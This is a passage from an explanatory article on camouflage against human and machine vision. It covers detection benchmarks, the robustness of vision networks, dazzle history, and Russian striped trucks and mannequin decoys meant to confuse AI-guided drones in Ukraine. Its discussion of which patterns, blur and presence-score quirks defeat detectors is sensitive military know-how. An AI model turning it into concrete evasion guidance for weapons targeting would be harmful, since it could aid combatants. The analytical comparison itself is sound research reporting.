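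Newer network designs appear to behave more like people. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew horizontal bars across 80 photographs. The bars were black or matched a colour from either the object or the surrounding scene. Volunteers saw each picture for 150 milliseconds, then a second picture without bars, and decided whether both showed the same kind of object.

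| Bars | Correct answers from 165 people |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| Black | 87.4% |
| Object's colour | 87.1% |
| Scene's colour | 85.5% |

The scene's colour made recognition hardest, as expected from background matching. Most transformers, a newer type of network that can relate distant parts of an image, showed a similar pattern. The older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern and did worst with black bars. King and colleagues point to earlier evidence that transformers, like people, rely more on shape.

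This result calls for caution because the difference between black and scene-coloured bars was less than two percentage points among people, and the networks had a different task than people did, choosing one of 1,000 labels. But if the result holds for real camouflage, a disguise that fails against an older network might work against a newer one, because the newer one shares more of our weaknesses.

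Colour is another source of mismatch. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues, 2023) describes differences that remain even when people and networks are shown the same coloured pictures. Animal eyes also record different colours than cameras do, so a tiger's orange coat can hide it from deer but not from an ordinary camera. The fly experiments avoid this problem because FlyNet takes in only brightness, but they therefore do not test disguises that depend on colour.

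Resolution differs even more. FlyNet samples each image at 721 points, while the standard version of RAFT received 416 by 416 pixels, 240 times as many. When Garcia-Duran and colleagues trained a version of RAFT on the fly's coarse input, it scored only 0.52 against the same white-box attack, compared with 0.77 for the standard version. Coarse vision may therefore have its own weaknesses, though the two versions also differed in their training. A texture tuned to the spacing of the facets in a fly's eye could easily lose its effect on a camera.

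### Shapes that only movement reveals

People are far better than some current AI systems at finding a shape that is visible only through its movement. For *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made three-second videos of dots that hid a word, object or human action. In the word videos, for example, the dots forming the letters drifted one way and the background dots drifted the other. A single frame revealed almost nothing. Viewers chose from six answers, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

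People solved the puzzles correctly 99.6% of the time. The researchers tested ten general-purpose AI models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best score was 16.8% when the models used a web browser to solve the puzzles and 20.9% when they received the frames directly. Removing the background dots raised the best browser score to 70.0%, and every model that received the frames directly then read all or nearly all of the words. The models could recognise the letters but could not separate them from the moving background.

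A camouflaged animal usually gives itself away when it moves, but against one of these models, an object that matches its background well might stay hidden while moving, even though a person would notice it at once. The weakness may not last, since the models date from early 2026. They also received only ten of the 30 frames in each second of video, even in the direct test. Software that computes optical flow should separate dots drifting in opposite directions much more easily.

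### People and machines searching for the same targets

People and machines agree fairly well about which naturally camouflaged animals are hard to find in still images. *SeamCam* compared a detector-based score with the judgements of 94 people, who chose the harder-to-find animal in pairs of photographs. The score matched the majority's choice in 78.8% of 2,390 comparisons. A measure of how closely the animal resembled its background matched it in only 54.1%, barely better than chance.

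The score is more generous than an ordinary detector's result because the program gives the detector the species to look for, then uses the animal's true outline to pick the best combination of the detector's predictions. The score therefore measures how much of the animal the detector could have found with ideal help.

People and networks agree less on false detections than on missed objects. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) found that people also had difficulty with the camouflaged objects a network missed. But when the network marked part of the background as a hidden object, people could easily see that nothing was there.

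Machines that are not deep networks can also struggle with the same camouflage as people. Volonakis, Matthews and colleagues (2018), in *Camouflage assessment*, built a model from filters that imitate the first stages of human vision. They tested it and 42 people on photographs of military helmets with different covers, taken in woodland and on a heath. The model's performance correlated highly with people's. This suggests that some camouflage works at an early stage of vision, so a machine designed to resemble an eye would also be vulnerable to it.

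*A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison with a standard detector. The researchers inserted a person wearing various camouflage suits into photographs of a city and of sandy scrubland. Six people, including two of the researchers, searched 64 of these images. The team also measured how far to one side of the target people could look and still recognise it as a person. They compared both results with the confidence of the detector YOLOv4-tiny.

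People took longer to find the targets that YOLO detected with lower confidence (a correlation of −0.65). YOLO's confidence also had a correlation of 0.76 with how far to the side people could look. Both correlations were weaker in 14 frames from a film of a real soldier's uniform in a forest, at −0.30 (not statistically significant) and 0.58. With so few frames and volunteers, the weaker results may partly reflect chance.

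Matching the suit's colours to the background made the person harder for both people and YOLO to find. Across all the images, matching colours lowered YOLO's average confidence from 0.77 to 0.63. Replacing a plain suit with an irregular pattern of light and dark patches lowered average confidence more, from 0.85 to 0.55. The pattern did not significantly affect people's search times, but they had to look closer to the target to recognise it.

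YOLO and people differed most clearly on one patterned suit in the colours of the scrubland. YOLO had trouble with it in both the scrubland and the city, especially when the person wearing it was close to the camera and the pattern was easy to see. In the city scenes, people had more difficulty finding suits in the city's own colours. Van der Burg and colleagues think the bold pattern broke up the shape of the body, so YOLO no longer recognised the arms and legs as parts of a person. That would be disruptive coloration, and it worked better on the network than on people. But the pattern did not follow the divisions between the limbs and torso, so the network may have failed because the figure looked unlike any clothed person in its training images.

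## Whether a disguise survives an observer that learns

Sceptics expect any disguise, animal-inspired or not, to work only until engineers retrain the network on examples of it. The engineers don't have to understand why the disguise worked. Labelled examples are enough, and every use of the disguise provides more. Engineers can also add a sensor for something the disguise doesn't change, such as heat.

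Some of the earlier results support the sceptics. A classifier recognised the black flapping robot once it was retrained on footage of other robots, and the predators in Reynolds's simulation, which kept training, succeeded in most of their hunts.

The hider can also change its disguise once the observer has learned to recognize it. Speaking about Russian military trucks with striped paint, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL in June 2026 that any one paint scheme would work only for a short time. But he said engineers would need thousands of images to retrain a classifier, and the army could then repaint its trucks and start the cycle again. How much this helps the hider depends on what each round costs, and on whether networks learn only the patterns they were trained on or something about camouflage in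 general.

### Training networks on camouflaged animals

The best evidence on learning comes from camouflaged object detection, in which a program must find a hidden animal in a photograph and mark the pixels it covers (the mask). Ike, Muhammad and colleagues (2024) explain in *Discriminative context-aware network for camouflaged object detection* that ordinary detectors look for common objects and "salient object" programs look for whatever attracts attention, so neither is suited to an animal with an unclear outline.

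Most research uses the same four collections of photographs, whose sizes *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) gives as follows.

| Collection | Camouflaged images | For training | For testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMO | 1,250 | 1,000 | 250 |
| CHAMELEON | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| COD10K | 5,066 | 3,040 | 2,026 |
| NC4K | 4,121 | 0 | 4,121 |

The usual training set has only 4,040 images because hidden animals are hard to photograph and tracing their outlines by hand takes a long time.

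Some early methods imitated biology. SINet (2020) follows the first two stages of a predator's hunt, with one part of the network searching for places where prey might be and another identifying the animal there. In *MirrorNet*, Yan, Le and colleagues (2020) ran a network on each photograph and its mirror image, reasoning that flipping a scene disturbs the natural layout that helps an animal blend in. Their measurements give this idea little support. On one measure of how different an object and its background look to a network, camouflaged objects scored 0.409 in the original photographs and 0.412 in the flipped ones, compared with 0.641 for objects without camouflage.

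*Deep Learning in Concealed Dense Prediction* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) classifies later methods by the kind of concealment they counter. Some networks extract finer detail to counter background matching, since an animal that matches its background in colour may still differ slightly in texture. Others try to suppress the false information from misleading markings, and others use motion to detect animals that move.

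*LAD-COD* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the photograph and an instruction to mark the camouflaged object. The model converts these into a list of numbers that represents the target. A separate network, trained on camouflage photographs, preserves fine texture and faint edges at four scales. The program uses the target's numbers to select the relevant parts of the image, adds those parts to the fine detail and draws a mask of the object.

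### How well they do

Researchers usually report four measures. The structure measure compares the layout of the mask with that of the true outline. The E-measure combines agreement at individual pixels with agreement across the whole image. The weighted F-measure is high only if the mask covers most of the animal and little else. All three have a maximum of 1. The fourth, mean absolute error, is the average difference per pixel between the mask and the truth, so lower is better.

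Two of these measures can make a poor result look better than it is. If an animal covers 4% of a photograph, a program that marks nothing has a mean absolute error of just 0.04 and a structure measure of about 0.5. The weighted F-measure is more informative, and it shows the largest improvement in Song and colleagues' comparison on COD10K.

| Method | Year | Structure measure | E-measure | Weighted F-measure | Mean absolute error |
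|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet | 2020 | 0.776 | 0.864 | 0.631 | 0.043 |
| ZoomNet | 2022 | 0.838 | 0.888 | 0.729 | 0.029 |
| CamoFormer | 2024 | 0.869 | 0.930 | 0.786 | 0.023 |
| MM-SAM | 2025 | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.808 | 0.023 |
| LAD-COD | 2026 | 0.898 | 0.955 | 0.854 | 0.017 |

LAD-COD did slightly better on NC4K, with a weighted F-measure of 0.879, although none of its training images came from that collection. This matters for the argument about repainting because it suggests that networks learn something about camouflage in general and don't just memorise particular patterns. But the animals in all these photographs hide in similar ways, mostly by blending in, so the result is weaker evidence that a network could detect a truck in a pattern unlike anything in nature.

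General-purpose models do badly on camouflage at first. *DGA-Net* (2026) attributes the failure of Segment Anything (SAM), a model that can outline almost any object, to the distribution shift between its ordinary training photographs and camouflaged scenes.

The newest version, SAM 3, outlines objects that the user describes in a short phrase. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that it reported a "camouflaged object" in only 2% of COD10K images. SAM 3 estimates where the object is and, separately, how likely the image is to contain one. A low presence score blocks every detection. When the researchers changed only this score, setting it to its maximum, the average overlap between SAM 3's output and the true animals rose from 0.010 to 0.469, on a scale from 0 to 1.

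The network had therefore located many of the animals before rejecting them. The wording of the request also mattered, since SAM 3 reported an animal in 67% of the images when the researchers asked for it by name. This looks more like a failure of recognition than of detection, in the biologists' sense. The protection is fragile because a defender can remove some of it without retraining the network.

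Wu and colleagues improved the results much further by training copies of some of SAM 3's components, which raised the structure measure on COD10K from 0.503 to 0.933.

### What still defeats them

Blur and noise hide animals from these networks far more effectively than fog or dim light. In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) degraded the COD10K test photographs in eight ways, at five levels each, and measured the results by the Dice score. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the network's mask and the animal, divided by the sum of their areas. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 73, the score is 0.73.

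SINet-v2, a later version of SINet, scored 0.734 on the clean photographs and 0.730 in simulated fog, but 0.566 with noise and 0.549 with motion blur, falling to 0.439 at the strongest level of motion blur. Sayem blurred the same photographs that the network had handled well when sharp, so this is better evidence that blur protects an animal than the earlier comparison between different video clips. However, the blur covered the whole picture, as when a camera shakes, not just the animal.

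Retraining recovered much of the loss. A smaller network trained on degraded images scored 0.685 on clean photographs and 0.614 on photographs with motion blur. When Sayem left the degraded images out of its training, its average score across all conditions fell from 0.632 to 0.591. The training and the test used the same eight kinds of damage, though, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would handle a new kind.

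Thin body parts are also difficult to detect. Sayem's network found the body of a seahorse against coral but gave uncertain results for its thin appendages, and it marked an area outside a pipefish as part of the fish. *CamoNAS* (2026) lists other difficult cases, including very small or very large animals, several animals in one picture, partly hidden animals and unclear boundaries.

The most serious weakness of networks trained to find camouflaged animals is false alarms. Standard training uses only photographs that contain a camouflaged animal, so the networks never learn that a photograph may contain none. In *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,000 images of camouflaged objects, 3,050 empty scenes and 4,195 images of uncamouflaged objects. Two leading methods, RUN and CamoDiffusion, marked a camouflaged object in about 95% of the empty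 test scenes and in every test image of an uncamouflaged object.

Retraining with empty scenes and ordinary objects reduced these errors considerably. RUN's false alarms fell to 7.6% on empty scenes and 21.8% on ordinary objects. Chen and colleagues' own network did better, at 5.0% and 18.1%, and correctly identified 93% of the images with camouflaged objects. For someone who just wants to find animals, a false alarm on an empty scene is more serious than marking a visible animal as camouflaged, which is a minor mistake.

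Even a 5% false alarm rate can be too high when hidden objects are rare. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 photographs and only 100 contain a camouflaged animal. At these rates, the network would find 93 of the animals and raise 495 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in six would be real. An imperfect disguise can still be useful if the observer can't check every alarm.

### Dazzle ships

The paint on the Russian trucks resembled dazzle, the bold geometric shapes that the British and Americans painted on ships in the First World War. The artist Norman Wilkinson argued in 1917 that paint could not make a ship invisible, so it should mislead submarine crews about the ship's size and course. After the war, the British found no clear evidence that dazzle had confused the enemy. The Americans pointed out that only 1% of their dazzle-painted ships had been sunk, but did not compare them with unpainted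 ships. In 1919, Leo Blodgett, a student at MIT, had observers look at model ships through a periscope and set a dial to the direction in which each seemed to be heading. He reported errors of up to about 60 degrees. Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, reanalysed his data and found that the patterns had shifted the apparent heading by only about 7 degrees. With or without dazzle, observers also tended to see ships as heading closer to the line of the horizon than they were, which caused a larger error of about 19 to 23 degrees.

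Modern observers make the same two errors. In *Dazzle camouflage* (2024), Lovell, Sharman and Meese used a computer model of the liner *Mauretania* and found that one type of pattern shifted the ship's apparent heading by about 10 degrees. Observers also judged the ship to be heading closer to the horizon than it was, which usually cancelled any benefit from the pattern. This second error was smaller in people with sailing experience, so dazzle misled them more. Experience doesn't always protect an observer, although theirs was with ships in general, not with the patterns.

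### Striped trucks in June 2026

Photographs of the painted trucks appeared on social media in late May 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two patterns, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and the other of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of each truck, including the wheels and tyres.

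Ukraine had recently increased its drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. According to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 such strikes in May. Some of the attacks used the American-made Hornet drone. RFE/RL reported that the Hornet's operator can select an object, which AI may have flagged, and let the drone complete the attack.

Outside experts inferred from the timing that the paint was meant to confuse the drones' software. Russia had used a similar measure since 2023, laying old tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings, but gave no figures.

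Humphreys attributed the stripes' possible effect to a distribution shift. In July, his group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, added in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that vision models often rely on very specific features, and that unexpected features can obscure them. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, suggested that the features models rely on might include dark green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion.

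One of the critics' two objections was that many drones carry thermal cameras, which detect an engine's heat whatever the truck's colour. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, thought that an operator using such a camera might not even notice the stripes. According to a more cautious comment reproduced in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the outcome depends on how a drone combines its optical and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat a truck gives off.

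The other objection was that people were still involved in the strikes. Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, said a human authorises every strike. According to an *Economist* article that Infobae published in Spanish, remote operators still flew most combat drones in July, and the markings were unlikely to fool them. White stripes may even help a person spot a truck.

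Neither objection rules out a benefit in the situation Newdick considers most likely, where software searches for targets before a person has looked. RFE/RL noted that such automation could let one operator oversee several drones. A truck missed by the software matters more when the operator relies more heavily on it to flag targets.

It is unclear whether the cycle of repainting and retraining ever began. RFE/RL suggested on 4 June that the swirling pattern might have developed from the zebra stripes. But Newdick had already described both patterns on 1 June, so they may have been in use at the same time. Brave1 said that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, but it has an obvious interest in saying so and declined to give details.

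No reliable data on the paint's effect were available by late November. The number of strikes alone would not measure that effect, because it also depends on how many drones and trucks are on the roads. A useful test would compare how often the same software flags painted and unpainted trucks under similar conditions.

### Orange trucks, a ship and mannequins

In August, TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* reported that some Russian military trucks were now orange instead of the usual blue. Its source was Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupied territories. He said it was unknown whether Russia was trying to confuse AI or had simply run out of blue paint.

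A photograph of the Russian cargo ship *Mechta S* in geometric dazzle paint, taken in an Istanbul port, appeared the same month. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, treated the paint as another attempt to hinder AI-guided drones, but gave no evidence of the owner's intention. UNIAN also recalled Defense Express's objection to the striped trucks, that dazzle was designed against naval rangefinders and made sense only for large ships at long distances. The objection applies less to the *Mechta S* because it is a ship, but dazzle was still not designed to fool drone software.

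In November, the Ukrainian channel Exilenova+ published a 12-second video of what appeared to be fake firing positions along roads in occupied territory. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes photographs of pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns. The trucks resemble the mobile teams Russia uses to shoot down drones.

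UNN thought the mannequins were probably meant to deceive drones with machine vision, but Focus.ua's *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* notes that the original source did not state a purpose and that analysts had only suggested one. In October 2024, UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* described similar mannequins that were probably meant to draw attacks from drones flown by people. The new ones could serve the same purpose whether or not AI is involved.

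UNN adds that no reliable data show whether the mannequins work. The nearest thing to evidence for decoys in this war comes from Ukraine, whose air force commander said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and air-defence systems, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. The claim comes from an interested party and doesn't show whether the decoys fooled people or software.

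### The cost of repainting and retraining

Computing is probably a small part of the work of retraining. Wu and colleagues trained their version of SAM 3 on camouflage and six other tasks in 17.2 hours, using eight consumer graphics cards. Collecting and labelling thousands of images of a new pattern is likely to take longer, although Newdick points out that engineers can also train quickly on simulated scenes.

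Retraining can damage a model's other abilities. When Wu and colleagues retrained SAM 3 itself, its score on a general test fell from 53.9 to between 45 and 49. They avoided this drop by training copies of some components and leaving the original unchanged. *CFCamo* (2026) reports that, even without such copies, a general image-and-language model stayed within 1% of its original scores on four other tests after being trained to find camouflaged objects.

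Retraining favours the observer because engineers can copy one retrained network to a whole fleet of drones, while the army has to paint every truck. But if engineers add thermal cameras, each drone needs its own, which may be a significant expense on a drone with a reported price of about $4,600 to $6,000.

A hider can benefit from the delay before an observer learns a new disguise. Suppose engineers need 10 days to notice a new pattern, retrain the network and update the drones. If the army changes the pattern every 30 days, its trucks are unfamiliar for a third of the time. To keep them unfamiliar all the time, it would have to repaint the whole fleet every 10 days. It would also get little feedback, because it can't see what the drones' software reports and learns mainly from which trucks survive.

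Engineers could try to end the cycle by training the network on many different patterns, so that it relies on a truck's shape and ignores its paint. They may not want to go that far because, as De Cubber says, a system trained to find military buses should not extend what it has learned to school buses. Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that civilian vehicles also use, and paint may be one of the few visible differences between a military truck and a civilian one. The need to tell them apart is the best argument that a learning observer will remain vulnerable to new paint.

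But the same reasoning works against the stripes once the observer has learned them. Newdick notes that engineers could train a drone to search for the pattern, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. A striped truck could then be in more danger than one left green.

### The animal counterparts

Each of these measures resembles something that animals do, but the resemblance is only partial.

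| Measure | Closest animal counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks | Disruptive coloration | The stripes stand out to people, and any effect may come from unfamiliarity instead of a broken outline |
| Tyres on aircraft | Disruptive coloration | The tyres add unexpected objects and may not hide the aircraft's edges |
| Dazzle-painted ship | Motion dazzle | A torpedo crew had to predict a ship's course, but a guided drone can correct its aim as it approaches |
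| Orange trucks | None that is clear | Nobody knows the purpose, and the colour is not known to match a background or a harmless object |
| Mannequins with mock guns | Mimicry of a dangerous animal | A harmless mimic benefits when predators stay away, whereas these decoys are supposed to attract attacks |

A better comparison for the mannequins might be the striped lizards that draw strikes towards a tail they can shed. In both cases, the attacker hits something expendable. But a mannequin, unlike the tail, can stand a long way from anything it protects.

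The name "dazzle" is misleading for the trucks, because the experts who commented on them expected the software to fail to recognise a truck, not to misjudge its speed. If unfamiliarity protects the trucks, the worldwide experiment with paper moths is a closer parallel, since camouflaged moths did better where similar prey was rare.

Masquerade depends on the observer's experience with the imitated object, since twig-like caterpillars fooled the chicks that were already familiar with twigs. A bird could learn to check every twig, but it would waste time on real ones. An observer looking for a zebra-striped truck doesn't have this problem, because the road has no harmless zebra-striped objects to confuse with it.
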